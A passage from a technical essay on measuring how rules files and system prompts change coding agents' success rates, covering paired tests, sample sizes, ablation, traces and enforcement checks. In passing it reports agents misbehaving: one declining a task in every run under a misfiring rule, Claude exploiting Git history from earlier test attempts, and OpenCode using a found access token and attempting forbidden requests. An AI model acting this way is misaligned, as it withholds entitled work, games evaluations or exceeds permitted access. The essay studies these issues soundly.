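McMillan's experiment would not detect a long rules file that lowered the success rate without lowering compliance. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays include a case where following a rule kept the agent from finishing the task. Under one skill in the repository, the agent had to stop and ask before doing non-essential technical work when a deadline was close. The replays used old copies of the repository, but the agent read the current date from the computer, so the recorded deadlines looked imminent. Sonnet 5.5 declined to do the time-estimate task in all six runs,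 so it complied with the rule every time but never completed the task. This loss wasn't silent, because a refusal is easy to see. Under the same rule, Gemini 3.8 Flash declined the task in three of its six runs and completed it in the other three.

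## How to detect a loss caused by configuration

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a loss of a few percentage points, and a team that tries a new rule on a handful of tasks has the same problem. A reliable test compares the agent's results on the same tasks with and without the rule, uses checks the agent can't see, and needs more runs than most people expect.

### Testing one line

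Suppose the online shop's team wants to know whether "Keep every change as small as possible" makes its agent fail tasks. It could proceed as follows:

1. Fix everything except that line, including the model, reasoning effort, harness version, tools and machine.
2. Collect tasks with hidden tests, and confirm that a known solution passes each one.
3. Run the unchanged configuration twice to see how many tasks change result by chance.
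4. Choose the smallest fall worth detecting and calculate how many runs it takes.
5. Run every task with and without the line, alternating between the two and starting each run from a clean copy of the project.
6. Compare the results task by task.

The first step is easy to get wrong. Dhuri's Codex CLI ran a different model from the planned one because the command that started it didn't specify a model. Hardware can also change the results. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic experiment, scores on a benchmark of command-line tasks differed by six percentage points between the machine settings with the most and least resources. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, labels every run with the model version, harness version and benchmark revision so that anyone can repeat it exactly.

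Alternating between the two configurations helps prevent a change on the vendor's side from affecting only one of them. Starting each run from a clean copy stops earlier runs from helping later ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the Git history from earlier attempts.

Published scores can't replace the team's own runs with the configuration line removed. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) ran eight benchmark tasks in Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort. The score was 21 points higher than predicted from published runs of the same model in a simpler harness.

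Hidden tests should check the finished work, because an agent's final reply can look right when the work is wrong. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on customer-service tasks, and 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed the full set of checks. In one run, the agent processed the same $15.50 checkout twice. The reply, the tool calls and their order all passed, and the mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

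The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Anthropic advises suspecting the task when a strong model never passes it. One benchmark marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and other problems and switched to a less restrictive harness.

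### How many runs a three-point fall takes

Suppose the rule lowers the agent's success rate from 70% to 67%. By convention, a test should have 80% power, which means it detects a real fall of the chosen size four times in five. It should also work at the 5% level, which means it reports a difference one time in twenty when there is none. If the runs with and without the rule are independent, the number needed in each condition is

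*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve for the chosen level and power. Here that gives

7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750 runs per condition.

Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces this number, because a task that passes or fails both times adds no noise to the comparison. Let *d* be the share of tasks whose result changes and *δ* the difference in success rate. The number of paired tasks is then

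*N* = 7.84 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

If 15% of tasks change result, with 9% going from pass to fail and 6% from fail to pass, the team needs 7.84 × 0.1491 / 0.0009, or about 1,300 tasks. Each task runs twice, for a total of 2,600 runs instead of 7,500. McNemar's test is the usual test for such pairs, and the study of eighteen coding rules used it to assess the removal of single rules.

The saving depends on how stable the agent is. If 6% of tasks change result, about 510 tasks are enough, but if 30% do, the team needs about 2,600. The procedure therefore begins by running the unchanged configuration twice. In one pair of identical rounds on CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each round, but 30 tasks changed result, 15 in each direction.

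In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that pairing cut the required number of tasks by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 model comparisons. Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that wrongly halves the required number of tasks. Some common calculators give the sample size for one group, and multiplying that by one minus the correlation between the paired results leaves out the other group's variance. In Kotawala's example, the shortcut gives 515 tasks instead of the correct 1,028.

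### What repeated runs add

Few teams have 1,300 tasks with hidden tests, but they can run a smaller set several times. With *n* tasks and *m* runs of each per condition, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

*A* / (*n* × *m*) + *B* / *n*,

where *A* reflects run-to-run variation and *B* reflects how much the rule's true effect differs from task to task. More runs shrink only the part with *A*. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that someone who cares only about a specific set of questions needs to consider only the run-to-run part. So 130 tasks with ten runs each can show what the rule does to those 130 tasks about as precisely as 1,300 tasks with one run each. They show less about what it will do to next month's tasks.

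Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs. They tested three models in two harnesses at two settings and ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median standard deviation was about 1.5 points. Detecting a two-point difference therefore takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per configuration, and a one-point difference takes 36. By the same formula, a three-point difference takes about four runs, or 2,000 task attempts, per configuration.

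Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. In one example, two runs at this setting produced the same text for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The "search" run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the "check" run searched the whole folder and solved the task.

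The models in that study solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks. Today's agents solve more, and their scores may vary less because tasks that agents almost always solve add little variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends measuring how much scores vary on one's own tasks before treating a small difference as real.

The analysis also shouldn't treat ten runs of one task as ten independent tasks. *SpatialBench* averages its three runs of each task, then calculates the uncertainty across tasks.

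### What a suite of 50 tasks can detect

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because changes early in an agent's development tend to have large effects. A suite of that size would probably catch a loss like the one Codex CLI had with the idempotency rule, as long as it included the kind of task the rule affects.

Smaller losses are harder to detect. With 50 paired tasks and one run in each condition, the smallest significant result is six tasks lost and none gained, a fall of 12 percentage points. If one task improves by chance, the agent must lose eight others for the result to be significant. The true fall must be roughly 15 points to give an 80% chance of a significant result, even if no task improves.

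If 9% of tasks get worse and 6% get better, the suite would show a statistically significant fall only about 3% of the time, even though the real fall is three points. About one time in three, the score wouldn't fall at all. Running each task ten times in both conditions, for 1,000 runs in total, would lower the smallest detectable fall on those tasks to about five points. Even 1,000 runs would be too few to reliably detect a loss as small as the one from Claude Code's word limits.

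A test on 50 tasks can therefore easily make a harmful rule look safe. If 15% of tasks changed, with equal numbers getting better and worse, the result would be compatible with a true loss of up to 11 points. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for agent tests, "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive". Under that system, most comparisons on 50 tasks would be inconclusive unless the rule did great harm.

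### Borderline tasks and easy tasks

Many of the runs in a large test go to tasks that a rule doesn't affect. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times on 32 scenarios. The model passed 15 every time and failed one every time, so all the variation in passing came from the other 16.

A team can save money by testing only such borderline tasks. Suppose they make up 30% of the shop's work and account for every change in result. A three-point fall across all tasks is then a ten-point fall among the borderline ones, and about 385 of them are enough to detect it. A sample of 1,300 tasks would contain roughly that many borderline ones, so the team saves what it would have spent on running the others.

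The choice of tasks depends partly on luck, since an agent that nearly always passes a task may fail it once in three trials. The team should therefore select tasks with one set of runs and measure the baseline with another. Otherwise, the chance results that got a task selected will distort the comparison.

The more serious drawback is that testing only borderline tasks misses rules that break easy ones. Codex CLI passed 99% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the rules file, so selecting for borderline tasks would have excluded almost every repository where the idempotency rule did harm.

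A loss of a given size also takes fewer runs to detect on easy tasks, because the results of an agent that nearly always passes vary little from run to run. Detecting a fall in pass rate from 99% to 96% takes about 420 independent runs per condition, compared with 3,750 for a fall from 70% to 67%. Anthropic recommends keeping a regression suite, a set of tasks the agent already handles, with a pass rate near 100%. A team needs both this suite and a set of borderline tasks, because it can't know in advance which kind a rule will affect.

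Conn's DeltaSelect instead uses published results to find tasks where one run best predicts a model's score on the whole benchmark. Only 22 of 113 tasks reached a modest standard of reliability. DeltaSelect also gives partial credit for the share of new tests that pass, which preserves information that a pass-or-fail score would lose.

Conn used eight of these tasks to revise a set of skills and instructions over 13 evaluations, which cost $27.86 in total. The final version cost 58.1% less to run than the first. Costs fell on all eight tasks, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008). The score rose from 36.46% to 42.36%, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.326). Eight tasks can be enough to detect a large change in cost but too few to show whether success changed. Tasks that separate strong models from weak ones well also may not be sensitive to a particular rule's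 effect.

### Testing many rules at once

The median rules file in Chakrabarti's survey ended with 39 instructions. If a team tests each one at the 5% level and none has any effect, it should expect about two false alarms. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁹, or 86%.

A stricter threshold prevents this but requires more runs. Kotawala calculates that the standard correction for 40 tests multiplies the required sample by 2.11, which would raise the 1,300 paired tasks to about 2,700 for each rule. Another approach needs fewer runs: retest only the rules that appear harmful in the first round, using fresh runs. Few false alarms will recur in the second test, although the first round may miss small real losses.

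Checking the results as they arrive and stopping at the first significant difference has a similar effect, because each check is another opportunity for a difference to appear significant by chance. In Kotawala's example, a test that remains valid however often someone checks the results needs 2.15 times as many tasks. Bhardwaj uses a sequential test, which sets the rules for early stopping before the runs begin, and reports that it cut the number of runs by 78%.

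Related tasks are another source of false confidence. If a rule confuses the agent about how one project runs its tests, every task from that project may fail together. The required sample then grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of tasks per project and *r* is how strongly their differences are correlated. With ten tasks per project and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the shop's team would need about 2,500 tasks instead of 1,300. Adding tasks from more projects helps more than adding tasks from the same one.

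### Removing lines and finding combinations

Once a team suspects its configuration, ablation can narrow down the cause. The team can measure a line's effect in two ways, by removing it from the full configuration and by adding it to an almost empty one. If the two effects differ by more than chance would explain, the line interacts with something else in the file.

Anthropic discovered the harm from its word limits by removing lines, even though the limits did their damage in combination with other changes. This method works when two rules cause harm only together, because removing either one fixes the problem. But a team may then wrongly conclude that the removed line was bad by itself. If either rule is enough to cause the failure, removing just one doesn't fix it, so both rules look harmless.

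Testing two rules properly requires four configurations: neither rule, each one alone, and both together. The interaction is the difference between two differences, so its variance is twice that of a single difference. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting a single rule's effect of the same size. The number of runs grows quickly with more rules. The 27 combinations in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* took 22,140 evaluations. That was feasible for single short functions, but an agent may work on a task for half an hour.

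If the loss is large, the team can find the cause faster by removing half of the file, checking whether the agent recovers, and then splitting the responsible half again. For 39 rules, this takes at most six rounds if a single line causes the loss. If the agent recovers whichever half the team removes, the loss probably requires lines from both halves. If it recovers in neither case, each half may contain a separate cause. Each round needs enough runs to detect the difference, so the method is impractical for a loss of three points.

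### What traces show before scores change

A trace is the full record of a run, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. Traces can show that a rule has changed an agent's behaviour long before anyone can measure a change in success.

Suppose the rule about small changes makes the shop's agent stop searching after the first match in 60% of runs instead of 10%. If only 6% of tasks need an edit in a second place, the success rate falls by three percentage points, and detecting that takes thousands of runs. But the change in searching is large enough that about a dozen runs per configuration should reveal it. The team can then write tasks that do need a second edit, where the harm will be much easier to measure.

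Traces from Conn's evaluations showed that telling an agent to continue "once" did not limit it to one continuation, and that suggestions from a reviewing agent could expand the work beyond the user's request. Conn added two instructions to accept a reviewer's findings only if they fell within that request. The next run scored slightly higher, but a single run can't establish that the instructions were the cause. Conn kept them because they addressed a problem visible in the traces and nothing had clearly got worse.

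Reading traces can also show that a score is misleading. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a test in which a new model seemed to beat its predecessor by nine points at data analysis. When the Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra read the traces, the gain began to look doubtful because the new model tended to add row limits to its database queries.

A change in behaviour isn't necessarily a loss. Gloaguen's agents ran more tests when they had a rules file, but their success rate hardly changed. Anthropic also warns against tests that require an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's author didn't expect. Traces are best for working out what to test, but the hidden tests should still decide whether the agent succeeded.

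### Regression tests for prompts

Programmers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Several recent projects apply the idea to prompts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the prompt or the model version changes. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) also recommends retesting after every such change, but its tests check the trace for particular actions, such as whether the agent looked up the right company policy.

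Both approaches have to deal with random variation. *CASPER* (2026) looks for regressions in slices, which are groups of related cases, because a single case is too noisy to judge and an average over all cases can hide serious harm to a few. For the shop, tasks that add a new route could form a slice, and the effect of the idempotency rule would show up much more clearly there than in the overall score. But each extra slice adds a test, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

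Cost is the main obstacle. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point fall takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, checking 50 scenarios once would cost between $25,000 and $75,000. A middling agent may need even more runs. A hundred runs are enough to detect a fall from a well-established 90% to 80%, but comparing 70% with 60% takes about 350 independent runs per condition.

To reduce the cost, AgentAssay summarises each trace as a short list of numbers that describe the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it used. Comparing these summaries had an 86% chance of detecting changes that pass-or-fail results never revealed. The method is therefore a good early warning, but it doesn't show whether a change is for the worse. Bhardwaj also advertises a 100% cost saving from reanalysing old traces. Reanalysis can't replace new runs after a prompt change, because the old traces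 don't contain the agent's response to the new prompt.

### Signals from real use

Even a good set of test tasks differs from what users ask for, so companies also watch their agents in production. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the old configuration and others the new one, and compares the results. Heule and Katz describe how Cursor does this and which measurements it uses.

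| Signal | What it measures | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Differences between users with the old and new configurations | Small losses when there are few users, and any harm the chosen measurements don't cover |
| Keep Rate | The share of agent-written code still in the project after a fixed time | Work the agent left out, and bugs nobody has found |
| Model-read reactions | Whether the user's replies suggest satisfaction | Failures the user hasn't noticed |
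| Tool errors | Failed tool calls compared with the usual rate | Wrong work done without any tool failing |
| Steps and cost | Tool calls, tokens, time and money per task | Wrong work that takes a normal amount of effort |

In an A/B test, both groups use the agent over the same period, so a new model release or a busy week affects them equally. But the test needs a lot of traffic. If 10% of conversations normally end in a complaint and a rule raises that to 10.3%, detecting the rise takes nearly 160,000 conversations per version, which Cursor may have but a team of ten developers doesn't.

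Averages over all users can also hide an effect. ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025) reports that when Cursor gave its agent a tool that searches code by meaning, the share of code that users kept rose by only 0.3% overall, but by 2.6% in large codebases. AI Engineer (2026) puts the threshold for "large" at 1,000 files and notes that the overall figure includes many requests for which such a search helps little. An overall average would similarly dilute the effect of a rule that harms only one kind of task.

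Keep Rate is useful because users often rewrite or delete bad code. But under the shop's rule about small changes, the agent's fix at the checkout is correct and will stay in the project. The missing fix on the refunds page doesn't lower the Keep Rate, and the rule might even raise it, since shorter changes give users less to delete.

Cursor also uses a language model to read users' replies to the agent. Heule and Katz consider a user moving on to the next feature a strong sign of success, and a user pasting in an error message a reliable sign of failure. Silent losses weaken the first sign, because a user who believes Codex CLI's report that all tests passed will also move on, and the error message may reach a different person weeks later.

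Cursor treats any unknown tool error as a bug and sends an alert when a tool's rate of these errors passes a fixed limit. Other errors, such as trying to read a file that doesn't exist, are normal in moderation. Cursor compares these with a separate baseline for each tool and model, because models make different mistakes. The comparison can expose a bad tool description or a rule that sends the agent to the wrong folder. It would have shown nothing unusual about the idempotency keys, since every tool worked.

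Steps and cost are the easiest signals to measure precisely, as Conn's eight tasks show, and they quickly reveal a rule that makes the agent run unnecessary tests. A fall in cost is harder to interpret. When Conn restricted the review of the agent's plans in two revisions, the cost of an evaluation fell from $2.64 to $2.01 and then to $1.86, but the score fell from 43.72% to about 30%. Someone tracking only cost would have seen both revisions as improvements.

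## Practices that reduce the risk

Few teams can do the thousands of runs needed to detect a small performance loss from each line of their configuration. Most have to rely on practices that make a harmful rule less likely or its harm easier to notice. The evidence for these practices ranges from controlled experiments to vendors' advice, and nobody has shown that any of them prevents unnoticed losses in general.

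### Leave out what the agent can find

A line that repeats what the agent could read in the project can still cause extra work, with little benefit. Gloaguen and colleagues tested machine-written rules files, which mostly repeat such information, and found that they raised costs without a significant gain in success. This is good evidence that repetition costs money, but weaker evidence that removing it improves success.

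Anthropic recommends filling most of a CLAUDE.md file with "gotchas", such as a project keeping all its type definitions in one file. The online shop's file can drop "The checkout code is in the checkout folder". It should keep "The refunds page has its own copy of the discount-code comparison" and a warning that the full test suite takes 20 minutes, because an agent would otherwise learn this only by running the suite.

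Zhang and colleagues collected 25,532 rules, of which 64.9% were project-specific, but they left this category out of their experiments. Their claim that a rule's content hardly matters therefore has little bearing on the most common kind of content.

Instructions that matter only for some tasks can go into a skill or a separate document. Anthropic did this with Claude Code's instructions for code review and verification. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* compared a file always in the prompt with a hint telling the agent where to look, and detected no gain in correctness. The main argument for moving such instructions is that they stop affecting unrelated tasks.

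Claude Code also has a `/doctor` command that helps users trim their rules files and skills. Users should check what it removes, since Chakrabarti found that a file pruned by an agent did worse than the original unless the agent could see why each rule existed.

### State the outcome and where the rule applies

Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that a review of Claude Code's system prompt had found instructions that were right about 90% of the time and wrong the other 10%. One instruction told Claude to always verify changes to what users see on screen, which is excessive for a quick change to a button's text. The new version explains why testing the server alone isn't enough and tells Claude to run the app after larger changes. Wu criticised this version too, because it doesn't define "larger" and some small changes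 also need testing.

The shop's rule "Keep every change as small as possible" has a similar flaw. It limits the size of the change without mentioning the result. A better version would be:

> Fix the requested behaviour everywhere it occurs. Don't change code that the request doesn't affect.

The idempotency rule that misled Codex CLI needs both an outcome and a limit on where it applies:

> On routes that charge or refund money, repeating a request with the same idempotency key must not move the money twice. Accept requests without a key unless the task says to require one.

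OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.5. Its customer service example defines success as a decision based on company policy and account data, with any permitted action completed before the reply. The model chooses the steps. This advice is plausible and fits the failures in the case studies. However, neither vendor has published success rates for the same rule before and after a rewrite, and nobody has tested the two rewrites above.

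### Use prohibitions for things that are always wrong

The advice to prefer prohibitions to general directives has the weakest support. It rests on seven rules in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, and the pattern depends on the threshold they chose for separating helpful rules from inert ones. Without that threshold, the difference between all the prohibitions and all the directives was not significant (p ≈ 0.13).

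Shihipar told Willison that the Anthropic team, by contrast, now gives Claude more context and fewer "do not do this" instructions, because the model responds strongly to such prohibitions and gets confused when a user later asks for something they forbid.

Whether a rule helps probably depends more on what it covers than on whether it is phrased as a prohibition. "Do not modify unrelated files" is right for almost every task, but Claude Code's former ban on long comments was wrong for very complex code. A team can reasonably ban what is always wrong, but turning every directive into a ban would create more rules that lack necessary exceptions.

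### Say which instruction wins

The rules file in Dhuri's experiment required idempotency keys and also told agents to implement exactly what the task asked, without giving either rule priority. A team can settle such conflicts in advance:

> If a rule in this file conflicts with the task, follow the task and name the rule in your final message. Don't add requirements for users or callers that the task doesn't mention. The security rules below always apply.

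The second sentence is there because an agent may not see a conflict when the task doesn't mention what the rule covers. The third prevents a careless request from overriding a rule that protects customers.

The best evidence for this practice is Xu and Wu's experiment, in which one sentence about priority stopped Codex CLI from rewriting existing code. That experiment involved a different kind of conflict, so the wording above might work less well.

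### Turn precise rules into automatic checks

A written rule works only if the agent applies it. Software can enforce some rules directly, with a test, a hook that blocks a command, or a linter, which is a program that flags breaches of coding conventions. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that generates such checks from a rules file:

1. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the whole project.
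2. A language model rewrites each rule as a complete statement and decides whether it concerns commands, patterns in the code, the structure of the program or a broader design principle.
3. Claude Code writes a short program to check each rule of the first three kinds. For design principles, a language model judges the code and can only issue warnings.
4. While the agent works, the system blocks forbidden commands and reports other violations. The agent gets up to five rounds of feedback.

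Sharma tested this on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using the agent OpenCode with GPT-5.2. The projects had no rules files, so a model wrote one for each from that project's documentation and settings. The system derived 788 checks from these files. In a second comparison, instead of the checks, an AI critic read the agent's work and gave feedback.

| | Rules in the prompt only | AI critic | Automatic checks |
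|---|---|---|---|
| Finished changes with no violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Median time per task | 185 seconds | 379 seconds | 240 seconds |

The rise in compliance from 67.0% to 88.3% is large, but the same checks were used for feedback and scoring, so it mainly shows that an agent can satisfy a check when it gets several attempts. People also reviewed 384 violations that the system had reported in existing code and judged about one in six to be false alarms.

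The critic's 50.3% is doubtful. The paper gives the same count (151 of 300) and the same average number of violations for the critic's results that passed the automatic checks and for those that the critic itself approved. One set of figures may be a copying error.

Task success also improved. With the checks, the agent solved 22 tasks it had failed with the prompt alone and failed 9 it had solved (p = 0.031). This difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the paper's three comparisons. Better compliance explains only part of the gain. With the prompt alone, the agent solved 54.7% of tasks when it broke no rule and 49.5% when it broke at least one. If the rule-breaking attempts had succeeded at the higher rate, the agent would have solved about five more tasks, but it solved 13 more. The rest of the gain may come from the extra attempts or from chance. The safest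 conclusion is that enforcing the rules did not lower success overall.

In Pylint, the project with the most checks (135), the number of tasks solved fell from three of six to none. Six tasks are too few to rule out chance, but the drop is a reason to look at each project's results separately.

Enforcement also increases the effect of a badly worded rule. Sharma's system interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere in the project. An automatic check for the idempotency rule would probably have made Dhuri's other three agents fail in the same way as Codex CLI.

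A check leaves a record, so a team can count how often it blocks something and read the cases. A generated check can be useful even if the team never switches it on, because it shows how a model interprets the rule. If the check for "Use pnpm" blocks too much, the rule needs rewriting.

A block is clearly better than a written rule for preventing actions that must never happen. Dhuri put a filter between three agents and a mock service. The agents tried to make forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter stopped them all. Without the filter, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 cases. The unfiltered runs all used the neutral file, because a mistake in Dhuri's script put every run with the rules file behind the filter. The experiment therefore shows that the filter works, but not how many forbidden requests the written rules alone would have prevented.

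### Give each rule an owner, a reason and an expiry date

A code owner must now approve every change to Claude Code's system prompt, according to Willison's interview. The team's less critical code often gets only an automated review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the team's code and that, by the team's account, nobody has a complete mental picture of it.

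A small team can apply the same idea by keeping a short entry for each rule:

> Rule: Check the refunds page when discount codes change. Reason: the page has its own comparison, which the agent missed in March. Owner: payments team. Retest: at the next model change, or by June.

The reason, owner and date can go in a log that the agent doesn't load, so they don't lengthen the prompt. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's log of failures and fixes made it possible to replay old failures and find a rule the agent no longer seemed to need. Chakrabarti's pruning experiment also supports recording reasons, although it measured compliance rather than task success. No study has tested expiry dates. The argument for them is that someone has to decide whether to renew a rule that would otherwise stay by default.

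These habits can't replace testing. Anthropic's word limits had a recorded reason and a trial among staff, and they still got through.

### Retest at every model change

In its account of the April 2026 problems, Anthropic committed to several safeguards for changes to Claude Code's system prompt. The word limits illustrate what each safeguard could catch.

| Safeguard | What it involves | What happened with the word limits |
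|---|---|---|
| Broad evaluation on each model | Every prompt change goes through a wide set of tests | The first tests missed the loss, and a broader set found it |
| Continued ablations | Staff remove lines to measure their effects | This is how Anthropic found the loss |
| Model gating | A change meant for one model reaches only that model | Limits written for Opus 4.7 also reached two older models |
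| Soak period | A change runs for a while before its full release | Several weeks of internal testing found nothing |
| Gradual rollout | A growing share of users gets the change | The change arrived on the same day as a new model |

The broader tests are probably the most important, since waiting longer doesn't help if nobody measures the right thing. A gradual rollout separate from the model release would also have left a group of users without the limits for comparison. Anthropic also said it would have more staff use the exact public version.

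Three of the safeguards have gaps. Soak periods and gradual rollouts apply only to changes that could trade off against intelligence, so someone has to suspect that risk first. Model gating relies on guidance in the team's own CLAUDE.md, which an agent can overlook like any other written rule.

Anthropic appears to have followed through. By July, Claude Code had a separate system prompt for each model, and only the most advanced models got the 80% shorter version. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change was an improvement, Wu said it could not. The team runs external and internal tests of coding ability, and is adding tests for behaviour that users complain about, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Wu acknowledged that the tests don't cover everything.

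It is unclear whether the safeguards have stopped a harmful change, because Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a record of the changes they rejected and the losses they missed.

A smaller team can start with the rules it wrote to correct an older model, and run its regression suite with and without them when the model changes. It should also test the model change separately from any prompt change, or it won't know which one caused a difference in the results.

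### Rules written by an optimiser

A team can also have a language model write its rules and keep the ones that raise the success rate. Arize's *Optimizing Coding Agent Rules (./clinerules) for Improved Accuracy* describes one such method, called Prompt Learning. The agent attempts a set of training tasks, and hidden tests score the results. One model compares each attempt with the reference solution and explains why the attempt passed or failed. Another model uses these explanations to rewrite the rules, and the cycle repeats. The final file usually has 20 to 50 rules.

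Arize used half of SWE-bench Lite to generate rules for the coding agent Cline and the other half to test them, and advertises a gain of 10 to 15%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the gain was 6% on the training tasks and only 0.67% on the test tasks, which is one task out of 150. The older GPT-4.1 improved more. The rules include instructions to handle edge cases and preserve backward compatibility, two of the four directives that Zhang and colleagues labelled harmful.

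Arize later applied the method to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and reported larger gains. On projects outside the training set, success rose by 5.19%, or seven of 135 tasks. With rules trained on earlier Django issues and tested on later ones, it rose by 10.87%, which fits five of 46 tasks. Arize argues that fitting the rules to one project is the goal in that case, which is reasonable for a team that always works on the same code.

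More seriously, the optimiser can also fit the test set. Arize tested each new version of the rules on the same test tasks and continued until the score levelled off or peaked. Suppose 15% of tasks change result between two identical runs. A score on 135 tasks then has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and the best of five scores will average about 2.7 points above the true rate. Rules with no effect would therefore appear to add nearly four solved tasks. This is only an illustration, because Arize doesn't report how many rounds it ran. A team can avoid the problem by choosing the best version on one set of tasks and measuring its gain once on another.

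Optimisers can also learn too narrow a lesson from the training tasks. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) tested this with hidden rules that applied to whole groups of items. At the fourth level of the test, an agent that applied each rule only to the example it had seen would score 20%. Three methods scored 22 to 24%. When given a hint that the examples stood for named groups, those three methods scored 42 to 48%. Two other methods got worse with the same hint because they guessed the wrong groups and applied the rules too widely.

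### What success rates leave out

A serious objection to pruning is that a count of solved tasks gives no reason to keep a rule about security, whether an optimiser or a developer does the pruning. Many rules exist to meet legal duties, protect customers' data or keep code easy to change, and hidden tests rarely cover any of these.

Sharma gives an example based on the code editor VS Code, whose rules divide the program into layers. An agent could put a new helper function in the layer where it first needs it, and the function would work. A test of the original task would never show the problem, which appears only later, when other parts of the program need the function and can't use it without breaking the layer structure.

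Zhang and colleagues add that better models may make such rules relatively more valuable, because training can teach a model good coding style but not a particular company's priorities. Their data don't test this prediction, though a model seems unlikely to know about an unwritten company policy.

Dhuri's experiment hints that written rules can affect security. In all five runs without the rules file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository. In five runs with the file, no such token reached the service, although the agent tried to use one once and the filter blocked the attempt. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove an effect. Still, anyone who judged the file by hidden tests alone would have seen OpenCode's score fall by 2.4 points and might have deleted the file.

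### When a rule is worth a known loss

A team that knows a rule lowers the success rate can compare that cost with the harm the rule prevents. Let *L* be the fall in success rate, *F* the cost of a failed task, *P* the reduction in the chance of harm per task and *H* the cost of that harm. The rule is worth keeping if

*P* × *H* > *L* × *F*.

Suppose the shop requires all code that reads customers' addresses to use one carefully checked function. The rule lowers the success rate on such tasks from 90% to 87%, and each failure costs £50 to find and fix, so the rule costs an average of £1.50 per task. If a data leak would cost £30,000, the rule pays for itself when it prevents at least one leak in every 20,000 tasks. The team can't measure such a small effect directly, but it can judge whether the rule could plausibly prevent that many leaks.

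The calculation also shows why silent failures matter. If customers discover the broken feature before the team does, each failure might cost £500, and the rule would then have to prevent one leak in every 2,000 tasks. Better hidden tests lower the cost of the rule, even if its wording stays the same, because the team catches more failures before customers do.

Legal duties are an exception to this calculation, because a company can't break the law to solve more tasks. The team can still look for a way to comply that lowers performance less, such as a narrower rule, an automatic check or a separate review after the agent has finished. If none of these works, the team should record the size of the loss and the reason for accepting it. Otherwise, the next person to run an ablation may see a better score without the rule and remove it.
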